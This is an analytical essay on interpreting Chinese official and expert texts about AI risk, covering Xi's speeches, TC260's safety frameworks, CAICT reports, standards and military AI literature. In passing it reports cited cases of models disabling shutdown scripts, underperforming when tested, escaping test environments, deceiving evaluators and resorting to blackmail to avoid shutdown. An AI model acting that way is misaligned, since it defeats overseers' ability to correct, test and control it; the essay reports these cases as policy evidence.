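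Some scientists close to the leadership were openly worried. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. He and his co-authors thought the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, put his name to a 2023 paper that mentioned human extinction. Xi has written Yao a letter of high praise, according to ChinaTalk. After the plenum, a *People's Daily* article called for research into "frontier safety technology".

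The argument against reading the decision as a sign that Xi fears an AI catastrophe starts with the word anquan, which can mean either "safety" or "security." The clause comes right after one on cybersecurity, and later official texts left its scope open. The decision also commits the Party as a whole, so it is weak evidence of what Xi personally fears. The scientists' views are even weaker evidence, since nothing shows that Xi praised Yao because of his warnings. Sheehan adds that China's leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States, and that their advisers liked to repeat the saying "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

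The neighbouring items count against the word "doomer" in particular. A government that wants oversight of food expects accidents, not that food will wipe out its population, and thinks inspectors can prevent most of them. The clause fits that attitude to AI very well. An analyst can safely write that in July 2024 the Party listed AI among large public hazards and called for a system to supervise it, but would need other evidence to write that Xi shared the fears of Yao and Gao.

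### Five questions to ask of the passage itself

Most of these objections came from looking at how the drafters put the document together. A reader can ask the same questions of any alarming passage and answer most of them before consulting other evidence.

1. Where does the passage stand, and how long is it? Chinese leaders' texts often end with a sentence or two about safety. A paragraph, or a place near the top, took a decision by someone.

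2. Is the phrase new? The right comparison is the last text of the same kind, such as the previous readout on the same subject. A phrase can be new for a leader but old in his ministries' documents, in which case he is endorsing their work.

3. Does the item stand in a long list of risks? Adding a line to a list costs a drafting committee very little, and leaving one out may offend whoever proposed it. What the committee put first, or explained at length, is more informative.

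4. Does the text address foreigners? A warning may then serve diplomacy. Sheehan points out that the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making. They had reason to sign it whether or not they were worried about AI.

5. Does any duty or office follow? "Establish" commits officials to more than "study" does, and a named agency or a deadline commits them further. Part of the answer may appear only months later.

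A passage can fail one of these tests and still be sincere. Leaders sometimes tell foreigners what they really think, and a committee may include a danger in a long list because its members fear it.

### "Unprecedented" risks in April 2025

The readout of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI is a good test case, because the Politburo had held a session on the same subject in 2018. In a DigiChina forum on the readout, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". They also found it unusual that a whole paragraph dealt with safety.

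However, Xi spoke of both "unprecedented development opportunities" and "unprecedented risks and challenges". Such pairs are common in official Chinese prose, and a drafter who had called the opportunities unprecedented would naturally have used the same word for the risks. The call for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response is better evidence, because the style didn't require it. In 2018 the leaders had asked only in general terms for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase that Xi repeated in 2025. The mechanisms weren't entirely new, though, since Wagner and Zhou found similar ones in the science ministry's 2021 ethics guidelines and in the national emergency plan, which the government had revised two months before the session.

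The readout doesn't list risks at length. Wagner and Zhou observe that Xi named no technology or scenario, so readers can't tell whether he meant rogue AI, fraud or unemployment. They think the session could plausibly have covered the most extreme risks, but this is unconfirmed.

The other specialists in the forum disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer called Xi's words his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected "imminent regulatory action". Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed even though the technology had. She noted that the readout never mentioned large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence. Wagner and Zhou thought Xi had amplified the existing policy without changing its direction. The consultant Paul Triolo wrote of an "existential threat", but he meant the danger of China falling behind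 in AI.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the readout with different things. Singer compared it with Xi's earlier statements, Toner with changes in AI, and Wagner and Zhou with documents that ministries had already issued. All of them could be right. Singer's forecast is the easiest to check. By September 2026 officials had produced guidance on loss of control and begun to draft a mandatory standard, so he was right about the direction but expected it too soon.

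Specialists also drew opposite conclusions from the choice of Zheng Nanning as lecturer. Toner described him as an old-school computer vision researcher and took his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest systems. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor pointed out that Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and that Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, had also written about its dangers. The contributor concluded that Xi's chosen experts were more like the scientists abroad who worry about AI than those who don't. But people often call new technologies double-edged swords, and Toner's remark about Zheng's field is more specific. Neither remark is strong evidence of what the Politburo heard.

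ChinaTalk explains that study sessions usually publicize a view the leader already holds. The lecturer may rehearse three times, and Party officials help shape the text. A new phrase in a readout is therefore more likely to reflect a position already agreed than a change of mind during the session.

### Three editions of one framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, so a reader can compare the passages on losing control of AI across editions. Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report, summarises those passages from the first two editions. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the official text of the latest edition.

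| Edition | How the drafters describe the danger | What accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | They can't exclude that a future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. | This was the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese framework. |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence may come before the same events. | They add a principle on preventing loss of control and propose circuit breakers. |
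| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and its development may outrun human control. | They describe models that refused to shut down and add an appendix on managing agents. |

The warnings in this table grow stronger every year. Version 1.0 describes a distant possibility, while version 3.0 describes a trend as already under way. The preface to 3.0 says only that the question of whether AI will escape human control needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), a mild response to such a danger.

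The principle on preventing loss of control changed in the opposite direction. In 2.0, its paragraph included the warning about shikong risks that threaten human survival. In 3.0, the paragraph is about shikong in the behaviour of agents, though it still ends by saying that AI must always remain under human control. Human survival now appears in another principle, as the last of four things a risk might harm, after the public's rights, the public interest and national security. It may be last because it matters least to the drafters, or because the list rises from small harms to large ones.

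The newest and most specific warnings in 3.0 are about systems that people already use. The document warns that a model may obtain permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The box names no company and may refer to American models, which are safer for Chinese writers to criticise. But the document's countermeasures also apply to Chinese developers.

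These warnings are part of a much longer list. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in all of 2.0. In 3.0, the inherent risks and the first three groups of application risks make 28 entries, and more groups follow. The 17 inherent risks include invented answers, biased algorithms, poorly labelled data and the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, lists further entries on ideological security, cognitive warfare and limits on carbon emissions, and reports that 26 organisations helped to write the document. With so many contributors, a long list is unsurprising, and the presence of any one danger on it shows little about the regulator's priorities.

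In their opening principles, the drafters make innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). In the same passage, they propose to "study" common rules for catastrophic risks. Quoting only the part about catastrophic risks would be accurate but misleading.

The intended audience is no easier to identify for 3.0 than it was for 2.0. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already declared the aim of promoting consensus among governments and international organisations. Version 3.0 includes a full English translation in the same file, and TC260 released it shortly before Xi was due to visit Washington. But it did so at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer's reason for calling 2.0 mainly domestic still applies, though the Washington visit is a reason to be less sure that 3.0 is too.

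A foreign ministry answer from the next day is a clearer case. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" when asked about alarming remarks from the American AI industry. He then argued that no single country or company could solve the problem. He had good reason to use the phrase whatever his superiors thought of the risk, because it let him sound responsible and support China's case for a larger United Nations role.

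Framework 3.0 is not law, but the duties it sets out are stronger than they look. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a "ruler" that regulators can use to measure companies. Its drafters want companies to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, and an official from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, an official from the regulator's technical centre concedes that China still lacks routine professional testing of safety guardrails. The report concentrates on these arrangements and gives no special attention to AI escaping human control.

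The appendix on agents takes up about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text. According to OhmyNews, it calls for operators to give every agent an identity, grant it as few permissions as possible, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel its credentials when they retire it. Wen also names agents as the main change from the earlier editions. The passages on agents deserve more weight than those on superior machine intelligence because they are longer, newer and set out more duties. 3.0 is good evidence that Chinese regulators worry about agents that break rules, but weaker evidence that they expect AI to take power from humans.

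Press reports can blur these two worries. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and asked developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Wang Lihong, an official at the cyberspace regulator, warned separately in September about advanced models that escape test environments. In the summary that opens Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the "new rules" target agents that escape such environments, but the article itself attributes that point to Wang, so an official's remark is presented as a regulation.

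### Xi at the World AI Conference

Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 is a better source than a readout because he gave it in public. In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Arcesati called it one of Xi's most significant public interventions on AI. It contained his first known reference to loss of control (shikong) as a risk of AI in particular. That reference is a little less striking because he had already warned of loss of control that January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

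He also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), a phrase the specialists in the forum considered significant. Arcesati thought it might signal that Xi was concerned about flaws in the design of models. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, stressed how prominently he had placed it, since leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it only out of duty. She called the change "a subtle but meaningful posture shift".

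The phrase appeared earlier in the regulator's documents. According to Wen, the framework's first edition covered inherent and application risks, and the second added secondary risks. Xi's speechwriters probably took the terms from there. If so, Arcesati's inference needs care, because "inherent" in the framework covers biased data and foreign export controls as well as models that misbehave. The borrowing still suggests that the regulator's way of sorting risks had reached Xi's speeches, which is a stronger finding than any single word would support.

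The influence then seems to have run the other way. The preface to 3.0, published two months later, refers to four "questions of the times" about AI, probably the four from Xi's speech that appear in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). He asked how to live with thinking machines, how to keep algorithmic decisions secure, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how to include everyone when divides are widening. Only the first two are close to the subject of losing control of AI.

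Xi's speech does not clearly pass the test of audience. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, and Lu argued that China's leaders had a growing incentive to show foreigners that they shared their concerns, because Chinese models were approaching the best American ones. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Either motive would probably have led Xi to speak more about safety.

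Arcesati and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China also differed over what would follow. Schaefer noted that Xi had called for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency response, and she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Arcesati was less certain of the motive. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech had linked human control to preserving people's judgment and power, a wider idea than stopping a rogue system. She also thought possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models might come from a fear of leaking technology. So a new restriction on releasing models wouldn't by itself show that Xi's warning had caused it.

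### Why a routine warning is weak evidence

By 2026, Chinese officials were saying that AI must remain under human control so often that a reader could expect the sentence in almost any official text on AI. A short calculation with invented numbers shows why reading it should hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and a new plan includes the usual warning. If the leaders do take the risk seriously, there was a 90% chance that the warning would appear. If they don't, the chance was still 80%, because drafters copy earlier plans and nobody gets into trouble for including it.

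In 1,000 such situations, the leaders would be serious in 300, and the warning would appear in 270 of those. They would not be serious in the other 700, and the warning would appear in 560 of those. The analyst has seen the warning, so he is in one of the 830 situations where it appears. The leaders are serious in 270 of them, so his estimate rises from 30% to about 32.5%.

This is Bayes' rule. Write S for "leaders take the risk seriously", N for "they don't" and W for "the warning appears". Then

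P(S given W) = P(W given S) × P(S) / [P(W given S) × P(S) + P(W given N) × P(N)].

The ratio of P(W given S) to P(W given N) determines how much W changes the belief. A ratio of 1 would leave the belief unchanged. Here the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, so the belief rises only slightly. Each calculation in the table starts from a belief of 30%.

| What the analyst finds | Probability if serious | Probability if not | The 30% becomes |
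|---|---|---|---|
| The routine warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 32.5% |
| No routine warning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 17.6% |
| A new and specific warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 72% |

A new and specific warning is strong evidence that leaders are serious because, although unlikely even when they are, it is much less likely when they aren't. Once a warning has become a routine formula, its absence is more informative than its presence but easier to overlook. An analyst who collects only warnings will never notice that one has gone missing.

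The rule assumes that S and N cover all the possibilities, but real leaders may take the risk from agents seriously and dismiss the risk from superintelligence. The analyst should also choose the two probabilities before considering how the passage fits their theory. Nobody can measure the 0.8 directly, but texts on other subjects help to estimate it. If the same ministry also demands that quantum computing or gene editing remain "controllable", the sentence about AI is probably habit.

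A further warning also counts as new evidence only if it is independent of the earlier ones. Ten independent documents with the routine warning would together raise the 30% to about 58%. If the later drafters copied the first document, their copies add almost nothing.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the analyst didn't go looking for the passage. Suppose an alarming sentence turns up in 5% of documents when leaders are unconcerned and in 30% when they are serious. Finding one in a single document picked at random would be strong evidence that leaders are serious, as in the last row of the table. But someone who searches 50 independent documents will find at least one such sentence 92% of the time even if leaders are unconcerned. Finding one then raises the probability that leaders are serious from 30% to only about 32%. Many striking quotations reach foreign reports through such searches,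 and the reports rarely mention how many documents the search covered.

### When boilerplate binds officials

Officials can act on a leader's words even when no one knows whether he believes them. Xi spoke about blockchain at a study session in 2019, and the industry ministry quoted that session in its blockchain guidance two years later, according to ChinaTalk. Officials can cite a leader's words when they want a budget or a new rule, and after an accident they would have trouble explaining why they had ignored those words.

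Some of the language about controlling AI has followed this path. Xi's 2023 initiative repeated the demand for human control from the science ministry's 2021 norms. In May 2026 the three agencies that issued the policy on agents said that users should keep the final decision. Xi first called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025. He repeated the call in Shanghai, and by September 2026 it was in the principles of 3.0. Its third appearance is weak evidence of what Xi fears, but it shows that drafters now treat the phrase as an instruction.

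ChinaTalk judged in spring 2025 that the Third Plenum's clause had yet to produce anything substantive. By then China had set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer thought was gaining influence but ChinaTalk regarded as mostly a place to talk to foreigners. An agency can also benefit from repeating a phrase. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the cyberspace regulator has been in no hurry to add binding AI rules since those for generative AI, and that updating the framework every year keeps it influential. The regulator would therefore have a reason to publish a new edition every September even if nobody's fears had changed.

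Repetition of the phrase "always under human control" is weak evidence of what leaders believe, for the reasons in the calculation, but each repetition makes it harder for a ministry to claim that it had no instruction. The phrase doesn't determine which danger the ministry will act on. China has begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the first in the world. The standard's drafters could turn the phrase into a requirement that a shopping agent ask before it spends money. Years of boilerplate would then have led to a real duty for companies, but one that had little to do with the catastrophe foreign readers had in mind.

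## Reading passages that play down AI's dangers or importance

Some Chinese passages make AI, or the danger from it, sound less significant than foreign readers expect. An institute ranks loss of control low among risks, an economist doubts that AI has raised productivity, and a laboratory writes that military AI in China is in its infancy. Someone who reads only one such sentence may conclude that China doesn't care about severe risks, that it isn't trying to build the most advanced AI, or that its AI is too weak to matter. The texts don't support conclusions that strong.

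### Low priority is not disbelief

On 24 November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, published a report on AI safety that ranks risks by how urgently they need governing. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT considered how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

| Priority | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
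| Medium | Fairly low severity, but likely and technically mature | Chatbots in certain industries leaking data |
| Medium-low | Very high severity, but unlikely soon and technically immature | Self-awareness or loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| Low | Still experimental, or limited in reach | New applications at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT ranked the danger from AGI, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, as "medium-low priority" because of its ratings on two of three variables. It rated the third, severity, as very high, so quoting only the priority makes CAICT sound dismissive of the danger. CAICT also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, which would make little sense if its researchers thought the danger imaginary.

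A researcher can call a risk low in the near term and still worry about it. If she sees a 1% chance that AI will escape human control within three years and a 30% chance within 25 years, she would be right to call the near-term likelihood low, but she would still be more worried than most people.

Other texts from the institute support this reading. In January 2026 it published a second report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (CAICT 2026), which is easy to confuse with the first because the titles are very similar and Ding has translated parts of both. The second report cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. In the closing pages, CAICT writes that AI may one day surpass human intelligence and that it is hugely uncertain whether AI's behaviour will stay in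 line with people's core interests.

That warning comes in a paragraph on the distant future. CAICT first discusses four tasks for the short and medium term: tracing AI-generated content, explaining AI decisions, managing AI within companies, and testing it industry by industry. As in the November ranking, present problems come first.

Two CAICT employees, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, are also listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the November 2025 report that warns of threats to human survival. The list includes people who only sent comments, so it doesn't show that CAICT endorses the report. Still, it would be odd to write that CAICT had never taken such threats seriously. A fair summary is that CAICT considers loss of control possible and very severe, but thinks other risks should come first for now.

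CAICT may also have an interest in ranking the risks in this order. As Ding describes, it invites companies to register their models for safety tests and issues certificates, so it benefits when people worry about risks it can test. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Non-experts got working attack code from them in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated two models high-risk. It has no comparable test for a self-aware machine. This interest is a reason to doubt the exact order of the ranking, but the coding results alone are worrying enough to justify ranking cyberattacks high.

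The ranking can also go out of date, because likelihood and technical maturity can change within a year, even though severity may stay the same for decades. In September 2026, TC260 wrote in Framework 3.0 that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement. If CAICT's researchers agree, their own method should rank loss of control higher, so a reader should look for a newer edition before quoting the old rank.

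### What standards can show about concerns they leave out

CSET (2025) summarised its translations of five Chinese documents on AI standards, as they stood on 19 December 2025. It concluded that together the standards reflect the leadership's concern that generative AI may produce content the Party finds objectionable. The draft standard for public AI services, for instance, is mainly meant to prevent output such as pornography, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The February 2024 technical document behind it lists more than 30 risks and covers how a chatbot should answer questions about Chinese history.

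Chinese regulators may worry about worse dangers than the five documents mention. Two of the documents are drafts about training data and the people who label it, where even very frightened drafters would have had little reason to mention AI escaping human control. As with the routine warnings in the previous section, a missing warning is informative only if a worried drafter would probably have included it.

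A standard also needs a test that a company can pass or fail. An inspector can sample a chatbot's answers and count the forbidden ones, but there is no agreed test of whether a future system will obey its operators. A standard on loss of control would therefore come later than one on political content, even if regulators feared both equally.

TC260 is the best evidence against the inference, because it wrote both the rules on political content and the frameworks that warn of AI competing with humans for control. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's 2025 Politburo session, Wagner and Zhou noted more generally that existing regulations dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, while standards bodies and national security experts increasingly referred to advanced risks, including existential ones.

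Late publication may explain some of the silence. CSET reports that the standards body has often held back the full text of new generative AI standards for months. It finalised the requirements for public services in April 2025 but published them two months later, so anyone counting topics in the public standards that May would have been counting drafts.

A summary also isn't enough to show that a standard ignores severe risks, since CSET's summary of a document with more than 30 risks is only one paragraph long. Before making that claim, an analyst should search the full translation for words such as "deceive", "self-replicate" and "biological weapons", as well as "loss of control".

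The standards do support the narrower claim that China turned its worry about political content into detailed requirements much sooner than its worry about loss of control. That claim covers only what the documents require, since CSET thinks it is unclear how closely companies will follow them in the rush to release new models.

### Adoption or AGI

The second inference is drawn from texts that praise the practical use of AI and don't mention AGI. In the DigiChina forum, the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through adoption, "instead of a race toward the elusive" AGI. She pointed to the readout's attention to applications and to Xi's 2020 principle that economic value should guide research. She added that after ChatGPT came out, the government worked on market reform and on access to computing power and data, and did not put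 its key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

Johnson (2025) rejects this view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. He argues that the Party treats advanced research and wide adoption as two parts of one strategy, in which adoption brings growth and political support and research may give China its own AGI. Most of his evidence is official wording.

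| Text | Wording | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能) models and theory | The central government made it a research topic |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 | Agents with core human cognitive abilities | Two ministries and the city of Beijing back research on AGI |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | "exploring new paths toward AGI" | One city made it a policy goal |
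| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | "general large models" (通用大模型) | The ministry wants general-purpose models for industry |
| State Council's "AI Plus" blueprint, August 2025 | AI agents and scientific foundation models | The central government wants advanced models in wide use |

The first three rows are good evidence. BIGAI is the best of them, because ministries backed an institute whose stated purpose is close to what English speakers mean by AGI. The sources in the last two rows don't use the term. Johnson calls the capabilities in the blueprint "AGI-adjacent", but then writes that the blueprint confirms AGI as a goal of the leadership. He also concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018, and he describes Xi's 2025 remarks as a "tacit endorsement". These are Johnson's inferences, and a reader who cites the article should not present them as quotations.

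Part of the difficulty is that 通用 (tongyong) can mean "general" or "general-purpose". The ministry contrasted general large models with models for particular industries, so "general" there means that many industries can use a model, not that it thinks like a person. Even the full term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can be misleading. Slides on the state of the industry from 赛迪智库 (2025), a state think tank known in English as CCID, use the term but give market figures for large language models. When a province announces a competition for "general artificial intelligence" applications, as Anhui did in 2023, the entries may be ordinary products built on chatbots.

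Loke's evidence has gaps too. As Toner noted, the April 2025 readout mentioned neither AGI nor large language models. The government was regulating large language models at the time, so officials must have had some interest in them. The omission of AGI is therefore weak evidence that officials had no interest in AGI.

Much of the dispute depends on what "China pursues AGI" means. Chinese companies plainly do. Johnson quotes Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, who said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The state also pays for some AGI research. It is less clear that the central leadership has made AGI a goal, and Johnson's phrase "top-priority project" goes beyond the texts he quotes. His evidence also doesn't show that leaders would sacrifice adoption for AGI, though he doesn't claim that they would.

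Johanna Costigan's position in the forum is the easiest to defend. She thought policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Central budgets could move a reader away from her view, especially if they show money going to a few laboratories at the expense of applied programmes. So could the Politburo readouts from 2023, the first year after ChatGPT, where the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) would carry far more authority than it does in a city's plan.

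The leaders' ranking of the two goals may matter less to a reader worried about dangerous AI than it seems, because Alibaba can work towards superintelligence even while the government mainly wants better factories.

### Sceptics who disagree with one another

Six weeks after Johnson's article, the same Jamestown journal published *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), a survey of prominent Chinese AI skeptics. The two articles seem to give very different accounts of China. Fu uses "skepticism" to cover very different opinions, as some of his examples show.

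| Subject of doubt | Speaker | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Tan Tieniu, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Provinces needn't all build the same thing, which could end in overcapacity and bad debts |
| Large models | Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the cyberspace regulator | They are overhyped and still far from being production tools |
| Jobs | Cai Fang, labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | The benefits of technological progress don't trickle down to employment |
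| Growth | Wu Xiaoying, economist at Peking University | Heavy investment in AI hasn't raised productivity across the economy |
| Safety | Andrew Yao, computer scientist at Tsinghua University | Large language models pose "existential risks" |

Wu thinks that AI has made little difference so far, while Yao fears that it may become too powerful to control. Both could be right, since Wu is describing the present and Yao a possible future. An analyst who classed both as examples of "Chinese scepticism about AI" would misunderstand them.

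Tan complains about waste, and Xi has made a similar complaint. At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi asked whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Fu reasonably cites the question as a sign that leaders recognise the dangers of an unchecked rush into AI. But it doesn't suggest that Xi doubts AI itself, because a leader who thought the industry unimportant would hardly care which provinces specialised in it.

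Song-Chun Zhu is a harder case. He complains that the field is "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance", and that enthusiasm for large models has pushed basic research aside. Zhu is one of China's best-known critics of large models, but he also directs BIGAI, the institute that best supports Johnson's argument. He doubts that large models will lead to AGI and recommends his own approach instead. His complaint is also slightly awkward for Johnson, because the head of a flagship institute in a well-coordinated national project might be expected to be more satisfied with the field.

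Fu goes too far in calling doubt about large language models "the prevailing consensus". His evidence is a March 2023 survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and he admits in a footnote that the survey predates China's first AI chatbot. The article does show that professors and even a regulator's engineer can publicly doubt the benefits of a technology that Xi praises. Readers can therefore find a Chinese authority to support any view of AI's importance.

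### What 59 military articles said about weakness

The third inference, that Chinese AI is too weak to matter, often relies on what Chinese military authors say about their own side. Bresnick's CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) is the most careful collection of such statements. It covers journal articles from 2020 to 2022, so it is now a historical source.

Bresnick searched CNKI for titles and abstracts that combined AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant articles in full and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using military AI. People affiliated with the armed forces wrote 20 of these, researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 had authors in other organisations or gave no affiliation.

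| Area | Problems that the authors describe |
|---|---|
| Trust | Users can't explain or predict what a system does, and doctored inputs can fool it |
| Data | China has not fought a war for over 40 years, exercises are a poor substitute, and some records exist only on paper |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors lag behind the best foreign ones, and underwater sensors are too weak |
| Communications | Jamming cuts links to drones, and long-range links under water are nearly impossible |
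| Network security | An enemy could corrupt training data or take over a system |
| Standards | Developers build uncrewed vessels and other equipment without firm common standards |
| Testing | Tests are costly and can't cover every situation in a war |

Most of the authors thought that the United States was ahead, but many also expected AI to help China catch up with or overtake it, so the literature can be quoted in support of either view. The most quotable line, from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, is that "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy" compared with other military powers. Bresnick says this may be an overstatement. "Military intelligence" here almost certainly means forces equipped with AI, not spying. The articles also describe today's AI as "weak", meaning that AI in every country, not just China, is limited to specific tasks.

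Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed barriers, so they can't show how pessimistic Chinese military writers are in general. Even the share of 59 out of 130, or 45%, depends on his coding. Because open criticism of the armed forces can damage a career, he also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. If an author calls for better sensors, Bresnick infers that China's sensors need improvement. This is a reasonable way to learn which subjects worry people, but it would also find weaknesses in the most advanced army in the world, where researchers recommend improvements too.

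The appendix gives the Chinese for "deterrence" (威慑) beside the English keyword "nuclear weapons", which is worth checking before anyone repeats the search. If this is more than a printing slip, the search missed some articles, though the term for "weapon" (武器) would still have caught many articles that mention nuclear weapons, since it is part of the Chinese for "nuclear weapon".

Authors may also exaggerate China's weaknesses to win funding or reform. The vice chairman of an industry alliance for sensors wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones and that Chinese companies would find it "impossible" to get the most advanced technology from developed countries. He then asked for an industrial policy to fund companies that develop materials for sensors. Officers who want reform have a similar motive, because a commander is unlikely to reorganise his data system if he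 reads that it works well.

The sensor executive may still be right. A better guide to reliability is whether the author gains from the particular detail. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data is on paper and that staff seldom digitise it, so other units can't use it to train their systems. That is mildly embarrassing for their service, and the remedy is routine office work, so they probably didn't include it to win a large budget.

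Secrecy further distorts the literature in both directions. Bresnick warns that it would be "unwise" to take the articles at face value, because many authors have no access to the newest military technology and those who do would be unlikely to discuss it in public. Censorship, by contrast, probably removes reports of some of the worst failures, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

The articles also count against the first inference, that Chinese specialists don't care about severe risk. Many of the authors worried that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, or kill civilians and friendly troops. Some of this concern is practical, since soldiers won't use a weapon they can't trust, but practical concern can still make an army cautious.

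Later evidence rules out a general claim that Chinese AI is too weak to matter. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable one with downloadable weights when it came out on 16 June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its cyberattack and defence abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. By that measure, it was about six months behind the US models overall and four months behind on cyber tasks.

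GLM-5.2 is a civilian model, however, so its results in CAISI's test don't show whether the Chinese armed forces have solved their problems with sonar, jammed drones and paper records. Bresnick's articles don't show whether those problems remain in 2026 either. The armed forces' procurement notices would be better evidence.

### Questions to ask of a dismissive passage

1. Is the claim about likelihood, timing or severity? "Unlikely soon", "unlikely ever" and "not very harmful" are different claims, and a short quotation can blur them. Sometimes the author is dismissing only a comparison. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, reject the popular analogy between AI and nuclear technology. They argue that it overlooks how differently the two technologies work, and that thinking in terms of the Cold War leaves out every country except China and the United States. A headline such as "Chinese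 scholars deny AI is like the bomb" would be accurate, but their conclusion is that countries need a better-fitting way to cooperate on AI safety.

2. What exactly does the author think is overrated? It may be large language models, a province's investment plan or the whole technology. Zhu and Tan would both be badly misquoted as saying that AI doesn't matter.

3. Who gains if readers believe it? In November 2023 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the repeated development of foundation models a tremendous waste of social resources, and said that developers should build applications on a small number of models. Baidu had its own foundation model, so it stood to gain if others took his advice. This lowers the value of his remark as evidence, though economists with nothing to sell have also complained about duplicated investment in AI.

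4. Would this kind of text have mentioned the danger? A white paper on arms control that the State Council Information Office issued in November 2025 warned about AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. It did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues. AI Safety in China suggests that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had recently co-hosted, and notes that other Chinese government bodies have discussed the biological and nuclear risks.

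5. Could the author have published it? For catastrophic risk in general, the answer is usually yes. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, proposed planning for an AI "Chernobyl" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University published a report on risk in the age of superintelligence, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*. So a civilian scholar's silence on the subject probably isn't due to a ban. It is different with the failures of named Chinese products or weapons. CAICT, for example, left most of the results of its model tests anonymous, as Ding notes.

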